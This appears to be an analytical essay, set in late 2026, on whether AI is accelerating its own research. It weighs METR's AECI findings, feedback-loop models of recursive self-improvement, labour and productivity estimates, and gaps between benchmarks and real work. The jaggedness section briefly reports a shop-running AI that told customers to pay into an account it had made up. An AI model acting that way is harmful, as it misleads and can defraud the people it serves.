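This account goes back to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in a new class above Opus. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, Anthropic fitted pairs of trend lines to the AECI. If the trend broke at Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, the pace rose by a factor of 1.86, from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. If it broke at Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the pace rose by a factor of 4.3, from 15.7 to 67.4. The second figure is weak evidence about the trend, because Mythos Preview came only two months after Opus 4.6 and a single high score over so short a period produces a very steep line.

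Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days later and scored only 1.0 point above the old trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. At the old pace, 5.8 points is about five months of progress. Todd suggested that the Mythos score might be a fluke, that Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the ECI, or that it had increased training compute by an unusual amount. Mythos cost users about five times as much as Opus, which suggests a model about five times the size. A company can't repeat such an increase in size every few months.

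More models have come out since, and dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart to see how well a jump would explain their scores. A jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before fitted the scores quite well. New models take time to affect the research that produces their successors, so dprkay also tried starting the steeper line ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, which made it 1.69 times as steep as before.

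A rough calculation gives a similar answer. METR's line since October 2025 rises by about 29 points a year. If 5.8 of those points were a one-off gain from Mythos, the other 23 would be about 1.5 times the old pace.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that the jump looks convincing only in the public models. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, and a jump with no change of slope no longer fits the data. This is a good reply to the claim that nothing changed except Mythos, but it doesn't rule out dprkay's combination, which includes a change of slope. The dispute is over whether the lasting acceleration is nearer 1.5 or 2. dprkay guesses that it was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and has recently reached 2.

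The blogger nostalgebraist accepts the steeper slope but doubts that AI agents caused it (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*). The ECI frontier began to rise about twice as fast when reasoning models arrived in 2024, mainly because OpenAI's models began improving faster. Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. So each company has doubled its pace once, at different times, rather than the frontier doubling its pace twice. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

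This is the strongest rival explanation, because it relies only on a cause that has already produced a similar effect elsewhere. It also fits METR's view that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. But it doesn't explain METR's belief that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, and Anthropic redacted the evidence for that belief. Opinions differed within Anthropic too. Of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report, one favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic also redacted, and two mentioned hiring as a major factor.

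If reinforcement learning caused the change, Anthropic's line should stay straight at its new slope, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is increasingly doing the research, the line should keep getting steeper, and other companies should speed up a second time as their own agents improve.

### When does feedback run away?

Economists describe the feedback with a short formula. Let software improve at a percentage rate proportional to

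L^λ · A^(−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour, and A is the level of software, measured by how much a given amount of compute can achieve. The exponent λ sets how much extra labour helps. It is below 1 if, for example, researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better.

As long as people do the research, research labor (L) grows only as fast as companies hire. Each improvement makes the next one harder, so companies need a growing workforce just to keep software improving by the same percentage each year.

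Now suppose that AI supplies all the labour, and that software twice as good gets twice as much research done on the same computers. L then grows in proportion to A, and the percentage growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Multiplying by A gives the speed:

dA/dt = kA^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. If λ is larger than β, p is above 1 and percentage growth keeps rising. If λ is smaller, each improvement in AI adds less to research than the rising difficulty takes away, and percentage growth falls. The table shows the result for λ = 1 when software starts at 1 and initially improves at a rate of threefold a year.

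| β | p | After 1 year | After 3 years | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.9 | – | Infinite after 1.8 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 220 | Infinite after 4.6 years |
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 27 | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 7.0 | Quadratic |
| 2 | 0 | 2.1 | 4.3 | Linear |

AI does all the research in every row, but the outcomes range from infinite to linear. The ECI rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so even the exponential outcome would appear on it as a straight line.

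An acceleration doesn't prove that a runaway has begun. When AI first adds its labour to that of human researchers, L rises quickly and progress speeds up even if β is much larger than λ. In a runaway the acceleration would continue, and otherwise it would eventually fade, but one year of faster progress at one company is too short a record to tell which is happening.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

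*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) makes the most detailed argument that the feedback is already strong. Cotra works backwards from METR's doubled pace to how much AI must be helping researchers. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

**Software has to more than double its pace.** Effective compute grows through more training compute and better software. If training compute has not sped up, software must supply all the extra growth. If each used to supply half of the progress, software has to go from half a unit to one and a half for the total to double, three times its old pace. If software used to supply two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI didn't cause all of the acceleration. This step is sound as long as METR is right about training compute,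 though the range may be low. If compute grew fivefold a year and better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, software supplied only about 40% of earlier progress and would have to improve about 3.5 times as fast to double the total.

**Labour has to rise by more than software progress does.** Researchers have to test their ideas on computers, and AI help doesn't give them more chips. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, compares this to the first atomic bomb, which would not have been built in half the time if the Los Alamos physicists had thought twice as fast. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so progress depends on the square root of labour. Doubling software progress then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

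This is the least certain step, because nobody has measured how much labour matters compared with compute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, which lowers Cotra's range slightly, to between 3.5 and 7.4. But in spring 2026 Anthropic estimated that doubling its progress would take about a 40-fold gain in labour, which implies a weight of roughly 0.3. A doubling of progress could therefore mean that AI has multiplied labour by 4 or by 40, depending on the weight.

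**Ideas get harder to find.** Faster research also uses up the easy improvements faster, so the gain from AI has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten for this reason, and stresses that it could be substantially higher or lower. The feedback formula gives a rough check. Suppose software would normally improve threefold a year and has improved at twice that pace for six months. It is then 1.7 times as good as it would have been at the normal pace. If λ and β are both 1, researchers need 1.7 times as much effort for the same percentage gain, which raises the required labour from 4 times the old level to 12 times. If β is half as large, the required labour rises to only 7 times the old level. Ten is a reasonable guess within that range.

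Cotra adds that it matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a roughly twelvefold gain. A tenfold gain here means researchers do everything ten times faster. Giving each researcher nine assistants wouldn't have the same effect, because the assistants would have to coordinate and would get in one another's way.

### Do researchers get ten times as much done?

Cotra's chain shows what would have to be true if AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace. Independent measurements of labour can test that premise, and so far they mostly suggest smaller gains.

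Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's figure that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, their total output would be about 2.8 times as high (the square root of eight). The estimate barely changes with how easily researchers can substitute coding for other work. This is because they would have merged far more than eight times as much code if coding had become extremely fast and extra code were also very valuable. The larger the speed-up in coding, the less valuable extra code must be, so the two effects nearly cancel.

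Kwa's final estimate was about 2.5, because AI probably helps more with unimportant code. Other flaws in the calculation could lower it further. AI may need more lines to do the same job, and in an earlier METR trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when allowed to use AI. Researchers also use AI to write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before. If coding took up only a third of their time, eight times as much code would only double their output. But Kwa's calculation leaves out work other than coding, and AI certainly helps with some of it.

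Code output has also risen, from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters. If it kept growing at the latest quarterly percentage rate, it would reach about 15 times by the end of 2026. Coding alone would then account for a nearly fourfold gain. To reach tenfold, AI would also have to make everything else researchers do more than six times as productive. That seems a lot for work such as choosing which questions to pursue, although Anthropic's unreleased models may be much better at it than the ones people have tested.

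Self-reports aren't very reliable. In a spring survey by METR (2026), people who were asked about their use of AI tools reported working three times as fast at the median but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. In METR's earlier trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had little experience with AI tools, unlike Anthropic's staff. Still, METR's (2026) review of a February report by Anthropic concluded that the company's staff survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. The same caution applies to the twelvefold figure.

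The amount of labour Cotra's chain requires depends heavily on which of METR's figures it starts from. This table is based on the assumptions that AI caused 80% of the speed-up, software used to supply half of progress, and labour and experiment compute count equally. It leaves out the chain's last step, which is that new ideas get harder to find.

| Overall pace | Part due to AI | Software pace | Labour needed |
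|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× (lowest alternative) | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.3× |
| 1.4× (all developers) | 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| 1.9× (main estimate) | 1.7× | 2.3× | 5.5× |
| 2.9× (highest alternative) | 2.3× | 3.7× | 14× |

Kwa's 2.5 is close to the figure in the row for all developers. AI may have more than doubled its contribution between the spring and October, which would make both METR and Kwa right. If it didn't, the acceleration due to AI is probably closer to 1.3 than 1.7. Either figure would be remarkable, but the two lead to very different forecasts.

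### The case for an explosion in 2027

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took METR's central figures at face value and calculated that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

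They reach similar dates by several methods. Extrapolating the automation levels Anthropic has published gives late 2027, and extrapolating self-reported gains in labour gives mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027, counting only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November.

One of the forecasters' simpler methods assumes that AI causes no further acceleration. It extends the recent pace in a straight line and still reaches a superhuman AI researcher by about the end of 2027. This milestone could therefore be close even if progress has turned linear. Whether an explosion follows would depend on whether λ exceeds β, because AI would by then supply nearly all the labour. A toy model by Tom Davidson, which the forecasters cite, reaches superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can sustain an explosion.

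The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share much of their data, and the forecasters name METR's report as the biggest influence on their change of mind. Their full model had just failed to predict the speed-up, and they don't know why, so its February date deserves little weight. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the forecasts moved later. If the true acceleration is closer to the 1.4 for all developers, their earlier, slower forecasts were less wrong than they now believe.

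They are right, though, that the speed-up was larger than expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to be self-sustaining. His main reason is diminishing returns. Developers have needed exponentially more resources to keep the same pace, and ideas keep getting harder to find, so developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

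Yudkowsky's chain reaction allows a comparison between this estimate and METR's. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, each improvement leads to only 0.1 to 0.2 further ones on average, and the whole chain adds between 11% and 25% to the pace of progress. For AI to speed up progress 1.7-fold, each improvement would have to lead to about 0.4 more, which would make the loop only about two and a half times too weak. The lower speed-up of 1.3 would require a little over 0.2, near the top of Naam's range. The comparison is rough because the chain-reaction calculation holds only once the loop has had time to settle.

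Naam's article appeared on 27 September, six weeks before METR's assessment, and one of his arguments was that progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration. The new AECI figures weaken that argument, at least for Anthropic. They don't refute the argument from diminishing returns, which Cotra also accepts. The faster ideas get harder to find (the larger β is), the more labour AI must already be supplying to explain the doubled pace, but the less likely the feedback is to sustain itself.

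In September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much of the company's research AI performs. Campbell (2026) reported the main result in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, responded that automating tasks is not the same as automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress, let alone an intelligence explosion.

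Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk from July, uses programming to predict how AI will change research. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. The talk divides software work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering and maintaining it. Writing code was only about a third of the job, and AI has not shortened the rest. Narayanan expects research to go the same way. People will hand over every task they can specify clearly and will be left with the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to specify.

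That leftover work could severely limit the gain, just as the rest of a program limits the benefit of faster multiplication on a chip. If work that used to take a tenth of a project's time still takes as long as before, the total gain can't exceed tenfold. Cotra's tenfold gain would require that very little work still proceed at human speed, unless researchers chose different projects to avoid such work.

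Narayanan also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could worsen the slowdown if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

The best reply is that the AECI measures the models that the research produces, rather than tasks or lines of code, and those models have improved faster. METR's result is therefore more direct evidence of faster progress than Anthropic's chart of automated work. But the AECI covers mainly tasks with checkable answers, where Narayanan already expected AI to improve quickly. A higher AECI score is little evidence about creativity, which he considers the clearest example of a task that nobody knows how to check.

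His argument that the bottlenecks to superintelligence lie outside the laboratory applies less to this loop. A new drug needs years of clinical trials however clever its designer is, so superhuman researchers could not cure every disease at once. But AI companies can test better training methods on their own computers, so external bottlenecks may limit what AI achieves in the world without preventing it from improving itself.

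### The limit on experiments

Even automated researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips. Suppose research depends on labour with Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 and on experiment compute with a weight of 0.45. Better software increases only the labour, so a runaway requires 0.55λ > β. λ would then have to be more than about 1.8 times β, rather than only slightly larger.

If λ and β were equal, AI researchers would still speed up progress, but only to a new steady pace. Software would eventually improve at the same rate as experiment compute grows, which Kwa puts at threefold a year. The same formula gives about twofold a year with human researchers whose number grows by half each year. In this example, replacing people with AI raises the pace of software progress by about half. Lambert (2026) had similarly argued in March, in *Lossy self-improvement*, that self-improvement is real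 but won't produce a fast takeoff.

The usual reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments, so an AI that could tell in advance which ideas were worth testing would get more from the same chips. This skill, which researchers call taste, is central to the AI Futures Project's forecasts. If it keeps improving quickly, labour should have a larger weight than 0.55, though Anthropic's estimate of a 40-fold gain suggested a smaller one. The weights may also change as labour becomes plentiful, because a company with almost unlimited researchers would gain most from more compute.

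AI labour also uses compute. dprkay cites OpenAI data on its researchers' AI use. For a researcher near the top of the range, the daily cost doubled to $7,500 in about five weeks in the summer of 2026. Even if the true cost to OpenAI were a tenth of that, it could double only a few more times before becoming unaffordable. More efficient models would delay that limit, but AI labour would still take chips away from experiments.

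## Does the trend hold outside benchmarks?

The trend holds only partly outside benchmarks. Coding agents at OpenAI complete longer real-world tasks than they did in the spring of 2026, but those tasks are far shorter than benchmark results suggest. How fast their length is growing depends on how reliable the agents have to be. Revenue at the leading companies has grown at an increasing rate, partly for reasons unrelated to the models' capabilities. There are still too few controlled trials of AI at work to show a trend.

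### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

In November 2026, Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, made the most direct comparison between benchmarks and real work. He converted the ECI scores of the models OpenAI and Google were using into METR time horizons, and compared these with the task lengths the two companies had measured in their own work. At 80% success, he calculated a real horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google. The horizons derived from benchmarks were more than six hours, which is 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

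Other forecasts missed by more. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, was too high by factors of 111 and 114. Extrapolating from the ECI frontier of 1 September gives factors of 133 and 177. The factors of 33 and 41 are the fairest, because both sides of that comparison cover the same models.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses data from the company's researchers' sessions with coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had done what the researcher wanted. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, whereas METR times real people on many of its tasks. Google's figure comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which it updated in October. OpenAI's and Google's horizons are similar, so a fault in one company's classifier probably doesn't explain the gap.

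OpenAI published a second report on 18 November, with success rates for tasks that agents finished without human intervention. That condition is a strict one, since over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the earlier data had needed at least one intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two lengths of task:

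| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they finish 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, regardless of which curve is fitted.

METR's logistic curve can turn the four percentages into rough time horizons. Placing each group at its geometric middle, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives these lengths:

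| Success required | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 4 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, the horizon for real work is growing a little more slowly than the one METR measures on its benchmark, which doubles every 3.6 months. At 80%, it has hardly grown. Naam likewise found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The 50% horizon grew faster because agents' odds of success rose 3.6-fold on the longer tasks, compared with 2.9-fold on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success against task length.

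The 80% row is by far the least certain. Its values lie well below the task lengths in the data, and because the four percentages are rounded, the true change could be anything from a slight fall to a doubling. Two dates are also too few to distinguish exponential growth from linear growth.

Researchers may also have changed what they ask agents to do. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of requests to monitor training runs, but on only 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. OpenAI's September report had listed monitoring among the uses that grew most. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from a fifth of requests to half, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% with no improvement in the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also says that better choices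 about what to delegate could explain part of the gain. The bias could also go the other way if researchers who trust their agents more give them harder tasks of the same length.

### A delay or a widening gap?

Naam argues that the gap exists because benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, while real work is messy. Todd reports that METR rated the tasks in its original study for messiness, and that AI did worse on the messier ones but improved on them at a similar rate. If real work follows that pattern, AI's progress on it follows the benchmark trend after a lag. The lag would be about a year and a half, because METR measured a 50% horizon of 2.0 hours for o3 in April 2025 and OpenAI's agents reached about that level on real work in October 2026. But none of METR's tasks was as messy as original research.

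Whether the gap is growing also depends on the success rate. In early 2026, METR's best 50% horizon was 12 hours, about 14 times the 51 minutes for OpenAI's real work. By the autumn it was roughly 40 hours, about 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. That change is small given how rough the figures are, especially since the 12-hour figure is for an Anthropic model rather than an OpenAI one. At an 80% success rate, the gap grew from about fivefold to Naam's figure of 33-fold. His claim that the gap keeps widening is much better supported for reliable work than for work that succeeds half the time.

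Naam has responded to three objections. One is that the ECI may be the wrong basis for estimating time horizons, but METR's November result provides a check that doesn't use it. If the 50% horizon is about 40 hours and the 80% horizon is a tenth of that, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, benchmarks imply four hours of reliable work. This is still 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so a poor conversion from ECI scores to time horizons can explain only a small part of the gap.

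Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in his comparison. It hasn't published comparable data, so outsiders can't rule this out. But its best public model and OpenAI's have the same ECI score, and it would be surprising if one of them could handle tasks 33 times as long as the other in practice.

The objection about impossible tasks is the most serious. A benchmark needs tasks that someone can complete, but some real requests fail whoever attempts them, because the idea doesn't work or the data don't exist. If a fifth of real requests were impossible, no AI could reach 80% success, and its 80% horizon would be zero. If an AI's success rate fell as gradually with task length as Claude Opus 4.6's does, making 10% of tasks impossible would cut its 80% horizon to about a third, 15% to a tenth, and 18% to less than a fortieth.

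Impossible tasks could therefore account for all of Naam's factor of 33. They can't account for the gap at 50%, because even if 18% of tasks were impossible, that horizon would only about halve. They also don't explain slower growth, since a constant share of impossible tasks shortens early and late horizons by the same factor. Naam is right that benchmark hours don't carry over to real work, but the 50% figures are a better guide to how much shorter horizons are on real work.

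### Revenue

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. These figures look like faster-than-exponential growth.

Much of the increase comes from adding two companies together. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total, the total speeds up even if neither company does. For example, suppose one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold:

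| Year | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 315 | 100 | 415 | 4.2× |
| 2 | 1,103 | 1,000 | 2,103 | 5.1× |
| 3 | 3,859 | 10,000 | 13,859 | 6.6× |

Anthropic's growth did speed up in early 2026, when its revenue tripled in three months, an annualised rate of 81-fold. Todd thought this was unlikely to last because there weren't enough chips to serve that many customers. He was unsure whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold a year once it had caught up with OpenAI, or slow to OpenAI's pace.

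In December 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was stagnating. That could mean anything from a constant growth rate, which is exponential growth, to revenue that had stopped rising. The report came only weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra reached the top of the ECI, and a company can lose customers to a rival while its own models are improving quickly.

Revenue can also rise much faster than capability, because it depends on how many people use AI, how much they use it and what they pay. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, but nobody thinks the agents became four times as capable in those two months. OpenAI says such increases could come from, among other things, more activity, a switch to more expensive models and changes in how the agents work. If paying customers changed their use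 in the same way, revenue would quadruple.

A small improvement can also bring in many customers at once if it makes an agent just reliable enough to be worth using. But Todd expects competition from free open models to keep prices below the value customers get, so revenue may understate how useful AI has become.

Finally, revenue has a ceiling that capability may not have. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $90 billion a year. If that grew eightfold a year for three more years, it would reach $46 trillion, well over a third of the world's annual output. Their revenue growth will almost certainly slow before then, however fast the models improve.

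### Trials of AI at work

Controlled trials avoid most of these problems because they compare the same kind of work with and without AI. The best known is METR's trial from early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. The result was a useful corrective at the time, but the tools are now nearly two years old.

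METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the trial didn't establish that AI saved time.

METR considered the data unreliable and thought they probably understated the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30–50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 25% overall. But if the developer holds back two-thirds of the tasks on which AI helps, the measured saving is only 12.5%.

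This problem gets worse as AI improves, because more developers will refuse to work without it. The difference between the two trials is therefore a poor measure of how fast the benefit is growing. METR also had trouble measuring how long developers spent on a task when they ran several agents at once. The Rundown AI reports that more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers now average a daily peak of at least four agents.

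OpenAI surveyed 101 of its staff about what they would give up to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If the headcount figure is accurate, 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, so each person is about 1.7 times as productive. That is less than Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for Anthropic's researchers. The survey answers are also guesses about a hypothetical trade, and people have misjudged how much AI helps them before.

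### Uneven skills and famous proofs

AI's abilities are also very uneven, which researchers call "jaggedness". Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* traces the word to a study that Ethan Mollick co-authored, and describes an AI that ran a small shop for Anthropic's employees. The AI sometimes told customers to send money to an account it had made up, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman et al., 2026) proposes describing each model by a profile of its strengths and weaknesses.

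A model can also answer the same kind of question inconsistently. Suppose it answers 97% of easy questions correctly on a single try. If it always fails on the same 3%, its score stays at 97% however many times the questions are repeated. If its errors are random, it gets a given question right ten times in a row only 74% of the time.

Random errors add up over a long task, as in Ord's model of an agent with a constant chance of failing. An agent that has a 97% chance of getting each step right and can't correct its mistakes has only about an even chance of completing 23 steps, so a model can score high on single questions and still fail often at work.

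AI has done far better in mathematics than in shopkeeping. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, AI solved hundreds of the most important problems in mathematics in October 2026, many of which had been open for decades. Solving so many in one month may make it seem that progress accelerated sharply.

But steady progress can produce the same burst. Suppose AI's ability rises by 14 points a year and 300 open problems have difficulties between 168 and 172 on the same scale. If a model solves every problem below its level and none above it, AI will solve none of the 300 for years and then all of them within three and a half months. A proof therefore shows that AI has reached a certain level, but not how fast it was improving.

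The difficulty of an open problem is also hard to know in advance. A problem may have stood for decades because it is extremely hard or because few people have worked on it. Once a solution is public, later models can learn it, so the problem no longer tests them. Publication dates are not very informative either, because companies can save up results and publish them together, as OpenAI did on 6 October. The number of solved problems can also change after publication, since OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

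To measure a growth rate, mathematicians would need to rank a large set of unsolved problems by difficulty beforehand, keep the solutions private, and give each new model the same computing power to work on the problems.
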